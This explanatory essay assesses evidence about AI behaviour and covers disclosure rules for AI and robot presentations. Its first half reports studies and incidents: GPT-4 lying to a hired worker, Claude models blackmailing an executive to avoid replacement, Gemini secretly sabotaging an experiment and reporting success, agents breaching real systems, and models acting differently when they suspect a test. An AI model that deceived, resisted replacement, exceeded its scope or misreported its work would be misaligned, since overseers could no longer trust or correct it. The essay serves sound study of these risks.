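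According to Summerfield and colleagues, a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for GPT-4, which could not do so itself. They add that the prompts and transcript are not public, so it is unclear whether the researcher gave the model any hints about lying.

In the GPT-4 story, the model supplied the words and a hidden person carried out the actions, roughly the reverse of a Wizard of Oz study. The story is fair evidence that GPT-4 could compose a useful lie, but poor evidence that it would have thought of hiring somebody. It also doesn't show how often the model would lie to a worker who asked an awkward question. A full transcript would settle whether the model thought of hiring somebody, and a few hundred reruns would settle how often it would lie.

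### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* steered its models at least as heavily but explained how. The models played "Alex", an agent that handled email for a fictional company. The system prompt told Alex to serve American interests. The company's emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace Alex with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 of 100 runs.

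The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also closed off alternatives with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him. The researchers acknowledge that putting so many important facts side by side may have worked like the gun in a Chekhov play, which the audience expects somebody to fire.

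Because the researchers also varied the set-up, readers can see which parts of it mattered. These are the results for Claude Opus 4:

| Version of the scenario | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| Conflicting goals and a threat of replacement | 96% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% |
| Neither | 0% |
| Conflicting goals, a threat, and an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |

The result with neither a conflict nor a threat shows that Claude Opus 4 did not blackmail people merely because it could. The 86 per cent rate is harder to explain as obedience, because in that version nobody had given the model a goal, and the replacement had the same priorities. Other models reacted differently. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 80 per cent of runs with both the conflict and the threat, and in almost none with the threat alone, which suggests that the assigned goal mattered a lot for that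 model.

Summerfield and colleagues object that the study provides little evidence of how often models would blackmail anyone in a less contrived setting. Anthropic largely agrees, writing that it does not expect such scenarios to be common and that the research provides no evidence that models blackmail people spontaneously. They disagree more about phrases such as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions", which Summerfield and colleagues think attribute too much to a system that can play any role.

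They also disagree about how reassuring a model's obedience is. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a capable model that isn't inclined to scheme poses less risk because people can tell a compliant model what to do. Yet the blackmail rate was still 37 per cent when the prompt included a direct instruction against it. The same prompt also urged the model to pursue a goal, so the result partly reflects conflicting instructions, but operators often write those.

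### In defence of contrived tests

One example of a behaviour is enough to refute a claim that safety training has made it impossible, even if no one knows how common the behaviour is. In an earlier experiment, a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. The researchers called this an existence proof and declined to estimate how often it happens.

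Summerfield and colleagues reply with the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern can show which. This is a strong reply to the TaskRabbit story but a weak one to the blackmail study, where the model resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, although all the runs used the same scenario.

Contrived tests can also reveal behaviour that ordinary testing would almost never encounter. The overall chance of blackmail is a sum over all the situations a model might face:

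$$P(\text{blackmail})=\sum_i P(\text{situation}_i)\,P(\text{blackmail}\mid\text{situation}_i)$$

In its experiment, Anthropic estimated a 0.96 probability that Claude would blackmail someone in one particular situation. If one task in ten million resembles that situation, it adds about one case of blackmail per ten million tasks. Testers sampling ordinary tasks would need around 31 million of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one case. They can find the behaviour in an afternoon by building the situation, but they don't learn how often it arises. A headline that gives 96 per cent as Claude's overall rate of blackmail is therefore wrong, because the figure applies only to that situation.

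The best reply to the objection that the demonstrations are contrived is that agents have since misbehaved without anyone trying to make them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests of what models can do, and 24 come from public documents, most of which METR believes describe real use. Companies supplied the other two anonymously.

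Twenty-five of the cases combined overreach with deception, and in five the agent's steps could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests and relied on companies' reports for most of the rest, so the list is proof that such conduct happens, but we can't use it to estimate how often.

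Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 35 per cent), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The task was also to break into something, so the rate should not be applied to a model that answers customers' questions. But it measures actions with real victims, and Summerfield and colleagues had no comparable evidence to cite against their own argument in 2025.

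### How far training in good behaviour carries over

A reassuring statement could also come from a model that has learned to sound safe without becoming safe in other situations. Anthropic found something like this when it investigated the blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that nearly all the training meant to make Claude 4 harmless had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools to use. That training was enough for chats, but not for situations in which the model had an email account and faced a dilemma.

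They explain this by saying that Claude took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Operators who put a language model in a robot also usually give it another name, so they may get a character that the developer's safety training covers less well, even if the robot handles small talk very well.

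Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways to fix the problem. They measured misbehaviour as an average over three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's ethical reasons | About 3% |
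| A much larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1%, with roughly one twenty-eighth as much data as the larger set |

The result from training on advice is the most encouraging, because the training didn't resemble the test. In training, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it, yet the model then behaved better when it had to act. It also did best on a broader audit of its conduct. So training a model to talk well about ethics can change what it does.

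Training on near-copies of the test was less reliable. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the scenario, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A low rate of misbehavior on a familiar test is weak evidence of a good disposition, because the model may have learned only how to respond to that test.

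Anthropic's later experience has been less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier findings, since Kutasov and colleagues also saw several methods fail to generalize before they found better ones. An outsider who hears a model promise to respect human decisions can't tell whether the training that produced the promise generalizes well.

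### Whether models describe themselves accurately

Self-descriptions would be better evidence of a model's dispositions if they matched its behaviour, and in one study they partly did. Kutasov and colleagues trained a series of models on different collections of documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. Models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values also tended to blackmail less. The answers therefore helped to predict behaviour, though both may simply reflect how much of this material each model was trained on.

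The models' answers also depended on whether the researchers asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues take it as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the Claude persona. A reporter who asks a robot "what do you think" might get a different answer by using the robot's name instead of "you".

Models are less reliable when they explain why they did something. In a 2025 experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers slipped models a hint about the answer to a test question. The models frequently switched to the hinted answer, but their written reasoning acknowledged the hint only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. The text a model writes before its answer may not record everything that influenced the answer, so the omission need not be concealment.

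A report can also be plainly misleading. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory where the project leader had overruled the agent's objections to an experiment. In one trial, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a data file with zeros so that the experiment would have no effect. In its status report, the model wrote that the run had "COMPLETED successfully" and did not mention the change. It admitted what it had done when the project leader asked whether the report had left out any local changes.

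The same model gave a misleading report and an honest one in a single conversation. It gave the honest one when asked a specific question about a checkable fact. Such questions are better than asking an agent whether it is trustworthy, but someone still has to check the answers against the files.

Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario, 11 of them secretly. The 95 per cent interval for its rate of secret intervention is 34 to 74 per cent. Ten of the other eleven models made no secret changes in 200 runs (20 each), though many openly overrode their instructions. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they deliberately searched for failures and refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model that made no secret changes in 20 runs could also still have a rate of up to about 16 per cent.

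*SchemeArena* (2026) compares agents that are free to scheme with agents that are given guidance on how to do it, which separates the tendency to scheme from the ability. It also examines whether agents that mention scheming in their reasoning go on to act on it, and whether agents sometimes scheme without mentioning it. The second possibility is a growing worry. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so investigators who read the reasoning may miss more.

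### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when the situation looks like a test. Anthropic examined this in the blackmail study by adding a notice to the system prompt. It told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asked it to consider which before acting. These are the results of 500 runs, with the numbers of runs worked out from the published percentages:

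| What the model concluded | Runs | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| This is real | 107 | 55.1% |
| This is an evaluation | 324 | 6.5% |

In the other 69 runs the model reached no conclusion. The two groups in the table together contain about 80 cases of blackmail in 431 runs, or 19 per cent. That average is far below the blackmail rate in the runs where the model treated the situation as real.

The experiment can't establish that the model was hiding its true character from examiners, because nobody assigned it to believe that the scenario was real or that it was a test. Something else, such as getting caught up in the story, may have led the model both to call the scenario real in some runs and to blackmail Kyle. Anthropic itself cautions that a model's stated conclusion may not reflect the process that produced its behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues are wary of saying that a model "knows"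 it is being tested, pointing out that it can learn to tell test transcripts from ordinary ones without applying the distinction to itself.

A model that recognises a test does not always behave better. In 12 of its 20 laboratory runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that the scenario might be an evaluation. It made secret changes in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These samples are too small to show whether the rates differ. A model that suspects a test may treat the scenario as a game. If so, some alarming results are as weak as some reassuring ones as evidence of real conduct.

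A scenario described to a model as a test may also be real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A model that attacks a target it has been told is simulated may be doing what it was asked, so these cases are weaker evidence of hostility than they first appear. They are good evidence that models can do real damage while acting on a false description of their situation. Anthropic later ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, which suggests that such incidents are rare, though the search could have missed some.

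A public demonstration gives a model many signs that people are watching. If the system prompt describes a press conference, or the questions sound like a reporter's, good behaviour is mostly evidence of how the model behaves when it has such signs, and weaker evidence of how it behaves without them.

### What a reviewer could conclude from the inside

Developers have far more evidence about their models than any audience does, including training records, internal tests and usage logs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses such evidence to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. The argument links several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than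 it believes.

METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

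The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, described their review as relatively lightweight, and had agreed that Anthropic could veto or redact it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking their work. A longer investigation might have made them more or less confident.

Jurkovic and colleagues had much better evidence than a quotation from a friendly robot, but their reassurance still rested mainly on what the models could not do. That kind of reassurance weakens as models improve, and it doesn't show whether a model is disposed to behave well.

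### A ladder of evidence

The table orders the evidence from weakest to strongest and gives the conclusions that each step supports for alarming and for reassuring conduct. The middle steps vary the prompts and roles, as Zhang and colleagues did.

| Evidence | If it is alarming | If it is reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| One genuine quotation | The model can compose such words | The model can compose such words |
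| The same prompt keeps producing the statement | This set-up produces threats, and operators should change it | This set-up produces reassurance |
| The statement recurs with neutral questions and other personas | The model tends to talk this way, so its actions need testing | The model has a stable manner, which its training may fully explain |
| The model acts accordingly in one test with tools | It will do this in at least one situation | It held back in that situation |
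| It acts the same way in many realistic tests, with controls, that differ from its training | It has a disposition across such situations, and the developer should restrict or retrain it | It merits limited trust in similar work, with monitoring |
| It acts the same way in real use, without signs of a test, while somebody counts the failures | The count estimates the rate of harm in that use | It merits continued trust in that use, though not in rarer situations or for a more capable successor |

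The evidence from Ameca's kind words about its creator remains at the lowest step because nobody has published repeated runs with its instructions. The blackmail study reaches the step for actions in a test, and goes somewhat further because it included controls and several scenarios. Claude's later improvement is supported by tests that differ from its training, but METR's reviewers found reassuring evidence that went about as far inadequate.

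Alarming claims about a model are often easier to establish than reassuring ones because they claim less. One well-documented case proves that a model can blackmail someone, but polite conversations can't prove that it never will, however many there are.

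## What presenters of AI systems should disclose

Presenters usually know most of what an audience needs to judge an AI system's statements, including the system's instructions, the discarded attempts and whether anyone intervened. Few rules require them to disclose it. The disclosure laws that took effect in 2026 deal mainly with AI-generated content that people might mistake for human or authentic content.

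### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It places some duties on providers, who develop an AI system or market it under their own name, and others on deployers, who use one professionally. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the four duties:

- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
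- Providers of generative systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a way that software can detect.
- Deployers must tell people when they use AI to recognise emotions or to sort people by biometric traits.
- Deployers must label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

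Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A 2026 European Union regulation gave generative systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty, and that deadline has now passed.

The European Commission has also published guidelines on how it interprets the article. It approved the text on 20 July, and its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explained that formal adoption would wait for the translations. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), updated in November, offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

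The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots among the systems that must identify themselves as AI. They do not discuss staged interviews, but their definitions suggest how that duty would apply depending on where a robot's words come from.

| Source of the words | Must people learn that they are dealing with AI? |
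|---|---|
| Script, or stored replies chosen by simple rules | Probably not, because simple rule-based replies do not count as AI |
| Wizard | Not on account of the words, which come from a person |
| Wizard sending lines that a model drafted | Probably not, if the wizard properly reviews them and is the main party to the conversation |
| Language model | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| Agent | Yes, and the agent should also disclose whom it acts for |

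The duty therefore applies to a robot that composes its own answers, but not to one that recites a threat written by a joke writer. A company could comply fully by having a robot announce that it is an AI, without disclosing that it was instructed to joke about uprisings. If a hidden human operator is speaking through the robot, the same announcement would make the deception worse.

The guidelines recommend that an AI system disclose that it is an AI whenever somebody asks, even if it has already done so. This is useful to a reporter, but Article 50 does not require a hidden employee to admit to being human.

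The deepfake rule has a similar gap. If a company used AI to fabricate a realistic video of an android threatening its interviewer, it would normally have to label the video. The rule would not require a label on a genuine recording of the android reciting the same threat from a script, because the picture and sound would be authentic.

Researchers and journalists have exemptions. Article 50 does not cover systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, so a team can test whether people mistake a machine for a person without telling participants which one they are dealing with. Research ethics still apply, and this exemption ends when somebody uses the same system for another purpose, such as entertaining visitors.

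For journalists, the exemption for edited text matters more. The Guardian's 2020 GPT-3 article would probably need no label today, because an editor chose and combined the passages and the newspaper took responsibility for them. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to have someone answer for what the public reads, but it covers the text whose editing most affected what readers could learn about the model.

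### California's law and hidden marks

California's AI Transparency Act became operative on the same day as Article 50. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it requires companies to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, to offer users a visible label, and to provide a free detection tool. State authorities can seek civil penalties, but private individuals cannot sue.

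According to *SB 1000* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to amend the Act, the hidden disclosure must identify the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation, as far as feasible. The duty does not cover text, so it would not help anyone trace an agent's manifesto or a chatbot transcript.

The amending bill became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the bill removed a threshold of one million monthly users and narrowed an exemption for media and entertainment. The June draft also deleted the duty to offer a visible label. The bill's author argued that visible labels lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is authentic, a concern that also applies to labelling robot interviews.

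*California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, an amendment passed in 2025, adds duties that take effect later. Starting in January 2027, sites that host generative systems must not knowingly offer ones that omit the disclosures. For devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must let users add a hidden disclosure to what they record.

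### How C2PA records work

The best-known standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, a group of technology and media companies. A camera or program that supports it works as follows:

1. It writes a record, called a manifest, of how it made the file, for instance with a lens or with a generative model.
2. It computes a hash of the file's contents and puts this in the manifest.
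3. It signs the manifest with a secret key, and a certificate links that key to a company or device.
4. When somebody edits the file, the editing program adds a new signed manifest that refers to the old one.
5. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks up whether it trusts whoever issued the certificates.

If somebody alters the file without recording the change, the hash no longer matches. People can also remove the manifest, and many websites have done so automatically when users upload a file, so a missing manifest is weak evidence of forgery. A valid manifest shows who signed the description and that the file has not changed since, but the description could still be false.

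A flawless C2PA record for an android interview might show that a real camera filmed the robot on a certain date and that an editor made three cuts, which would help viewers judge how the footage was selected. It would not normally show who composed the robot's sentences, because a camera cannot detect that.

Marks on synthetic audio could even mislead listeners. Suppose a hidden operator types a threat and a generative voice program reads it aloud. A recording exported from the program should carry a mark because the sound is AI-generated, even though a person chose every word. A listener who checks the file and finds "AI-generated" may well conclude that the AI also wrote the threat.

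### When companies sell human work as automation

Laws against misleading customers and investors address the problem more directly, because they apply to false claims about a product, whatever technology it uses. The European Commission says EU law already prohibits misleading actions or omissions about a product's main characteristics. American consumer law prohibits claims and omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice.

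In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case over conduct that closely resembled a wizard demonstration. Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants and told the public that it eliminated the need for human order-taking. According to the SEC, the vast majority of orders handled by Presto's own version needed human help. Presto also failed to disclose that the first units ran on another firm's technology. It settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed not to break the law in the future. It paid no civil penalty, partly because it had cooperated and was short of money.

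Federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when the actual automation rate was effectively zero. According to the indictment, hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were placing the orders by hand.

Both cases depended on what companies told investors about how much work the machine did. They are a good precedent against a robot maker that raises money by claiming its robots converse without human help when employees supply the words. They are less useful when a company makes no such claim and lets people draw their own conclusions from a performance. Omitting information can also break these laws, but authorities generally have to show that the omission affected a decision to buy or invest, and someone who is frightened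 by a free clip of a robot has made no such decision.

The law also tends to punish companies for exaggerating what their machines can do, but a scripted threat may be good publicity without exaggerating any feature a customer would pay for.

### Labels on robot videos

Some robot makers already label their videos voluntarily. In February 2024, 1X stated that a video of its robots contained no remote operation, computer graphics, cuts, sped-up footage or scripted movements. This covers most of the ways a video can make a robot's movements look better than they are, but it leaves out the number of takes, which also matters. A month earlier, Elon Musk had posted a video of Tesla's Optimus folding a shirt and added only afterwards that the robot could not yet do this autonomously.

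Labels such as "fully autonomous" usually describe movement, because makers normally want to show off grasping or walking. Speech may also seem too easy to be worth certifying now that any company can connect a language model to a loudspeaker. The label may therefore cover only the movements, and guests at Tesla's 2024 event could not have learned from it who was speaking through Optimus.

Figure gave a fuller account of a March 2024 video in which its robot handed a man an apple and explained why. The company said that nobody was operating the robot remotely and that the video was filmed continuously at normal speed. It also said that an OpenAI model handled the language while Figure's own software controlled the movements. A viewer would still need to know the model's instructions and the number of takes to judge the robot's remarks.

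A better label would describe movement and words on separate lines, such as "Movement: autonomous. Words: remote employee." Nakajima's survey found that people who see no label do little better than chance at spotting remote control, so even a short label would tell most viewers something they could not work out for themselves.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

An online agent usually has no presenter. The European Commission recommends that agents disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for, but addresses this to the companies that provide them. Someone who runs an agent for purely personal reasons has no duties as a deployer. An operator can also tell the agent not to say who runs it, if the software allows this.

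Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to find the operator without the operator's cooperation. It relies on the fact that most capable agents send what they read to a model on a vendor's computers, and the vendor records each request against a customer account. The search has four steps:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team.
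2. That body places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent is about to read. In a support message, it could be an invented reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19.
3. It gives the vendor the canary and the narrow period in which the agent read it.
4. The vendor searches its logs for that period and finds the account whose request contained the canary.

An operator who expects this could remove the code by having software reword everything before it reaches the model. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues hide the signal in the meaning, for instance in an unusual combination of topic and tone. The agent needs that information to do its job, so removing it makes the agent less useful. In their tests on real agents, exact codes worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and the meaning-based signals withstood rewording.

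This might have helped Scott Shambaugh, the developer whom an agent attacked in February 2026. The agent kept running for six days, so GitHub could have placed a code in a comment for it to read. The operator used models from several companies, so GitHub would have had to ask each company. If the vendors still had the logs, they could also have helped show whether the operator ordered the attack.

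The method can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computer, and it fails if the vendor keeps no logs, as some vendors promise business customers. It may also lead only to an account that belongs to a whole organisation. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that 45.6 per cent of organisations run their agents on shared access keys.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A company that dislikes an anonymous critic's agent might use the process to identify the critic, and each search goes through the logs of customers who have nothing to do with the complaint. Chocron and colleagues would limit searches to authorised bodies and short periods, and would have vendors record the requests for audit. But they would keep each request secret from the operator, who couldn't contest it in advance. A court or another independent body should therefore approve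 any request for a name. A vendor could still warn or suspend the account without revealing whose it is.

The alternative is for every agent to carry a verifiable identity at all times. That would expose far more people, including those who use an agent to ask about an illness or complain about an employer. It would also cost more, since websites, vendors and operators would all need compatible systems. Otsuka and colleagues found that no existing standard covers an agent's identity from registration to accountability for what it does. Searching logs after a complaint is more proportionate, although somebody has to pay for staff and storage. Chocron and colleagues report that such searches can scale to large services.

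### What the norms leave out

Professional norms supplement the law. Riek's reporting questions are the most detailed, but they are voluntary. Under the American Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics, reporters should clearly label re-enactments. This arguably covers a rehearsed conversation presented as an interview, though the code has no specific rule on interviewing machines.

| Party | What existing norms ask for | What the party can usually leave out |
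|---|---|---|
| Researchers | The wizard's role, in papers and in debriefing | Details that a journal does not ask for |
| Companies showing products | Notice of AI; no misleading claims to customers or investors | Instructions, rehearsals, and the author of a scripted line |
| People who run agents | Notice of AI and of whom the agent acts for, mainly through the agent's provider | The persona file and any orders |
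| Journalists | Labels on re-enactments, deepfakes and unreviewed AI text | Questions sent in advance, and answers cut from the broadcast |

Researchers disclose the most about human control, although their audience is the least likely to mistake a laboratory robot's remark for a warning. The other three groups reach the public, and none of them has to explain fully who or what wrote the statements, how people steered the system, or how they selected the outputs to show.

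### A one-page disclosure form

A presenter could give that account on one page. The example below is for a fictional android, Mira, which a television reporter interviews at a science festival. The reporter asks whether machines will still need people, and Mira replies, "Mainly for spare parts."

| Entry | Mira's form | Could an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who composed the words | A language model composed all 12 answers. A staff writer wrote the greeting. | Partly. Surprise questions can rule out a script, but not a wizard. |
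| Full instructions | Attached. They include "You are a mischievous android" and "Tease people about robot uprisings." | Partly. Anyone with access to the model can try them, but cannot tell whether they are complete. |
| Questions known in advance | Three of the 12, including the one about needing people. | Yes. The reporter has the emails. |
| Human intervention during the event | An operator in the next room could reject an answer before Mira spoke it, and did so twice. Nobody controlled the movements. | No, without the operator's log. |
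| Number of attempts | The spoken answer about needing people was the model's second that day. In rehearsal the team asked the question six times. | No, without logs of both sessions. |
| Edits | The broadcaster showed four of the 12 answers and shortened one pause. | Yes, from the reporter's uncut recording. |
| Model version | Name, dated version and temperature, attached. | Partly. The model's provider could confirm them. |
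| Where the logs are held | At the company for two years, with a copy at the broadcaster. The company published the file's hash on the day. | Yes. The broadcaster can open its copy and compare the hash. |

This form lets a viewer see that the remark about spare parts is close to a commissioned joke, because the company told the model to tease people about uprisings, knew the question beforehand and rejected the model's first answer. A viewer without this information would see only a fluent, rather sinister reply that the model really did compose itself.

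The two entries that an outsider cannot verify are among the most important for judging selection. Presenters could largely solve this by handing over the logs before the broadcast, as long as the logs cover the rehearsals. The published hash would show that nobody changed the file afterwards, but not that the file was complete. A named employee should also sign the form. A false answer about a product is then a specific statement that a customer, an investor or a regulator can use against the company, which is much harder to challenge when it has not answered at all.

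An agent's form should also state what the agent could do without approval, whether it ran in the background, and which accounts it could use. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 incidents and found that reports rarely documented approval rules, background running and the scope of the agent's actions consistently enough to analyse. They argue that these settings strongly affect what a person can notice, stop or undo when an agent fails. Incidents would be easier to investigate if operators recorded the settings beforehand.

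### Objections to the form

Companies may object that their instructions are trade secrets. Publishing a system prompt can reveal valuable work and help people get around its restrictions. But xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts after somebody changed them without authorisation, which suggests that a company can tolerate publication. A company that refuses to publish the whole prompt could publish only the parts about the robot's character and the subjects of the interview, and let the broadcaster read the rest in confidence. It should state on the form that it has left parts out.

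Performers have a stronger objection to disclosure. An audience at a comedy show doesn't want a notice about staff writers before every punchline, and people can enjoy a character without believing in it. The AI Act allows for this with deepfakes in evidently artistic or satirical works, which must be labelled in a way that doesn't spoil the enjoyment. An android's presenters could likewise print the disclosure in the programme or explain the trick at the end. But a clip may circulate without the ending. If the presenters release a clip themselves, they should put a short label in the picture, because a description below the video is easier to lose.

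The form can be useful even though hardly anyone will read a full page and, as the European Commission warns, people stop paying attention to notices they see too often. A single reporter or fact-checker who reads it can correct a misleading headline, and a presenter who has to write "second attempt" may decide to keep the first answer.

Everyone else needs a version short enough for the bottom of a television screen. It should give the source of the words first, then the steering and selection that most affected them. For Mira, the caption could be "AI wrote these answers, with instructions to tease people about robots. Staff could reject replies, and rejected two. We show four of 12." For a scripted robot, "Company writers wrote this robot's lines" is enough, and for a robot with a hidden human operator, "An employee is speaking through this robot" is enough. If the broadcaster has asked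 and the presenter won't answer, the caption should be "The company would not say who wrote the robot's words".
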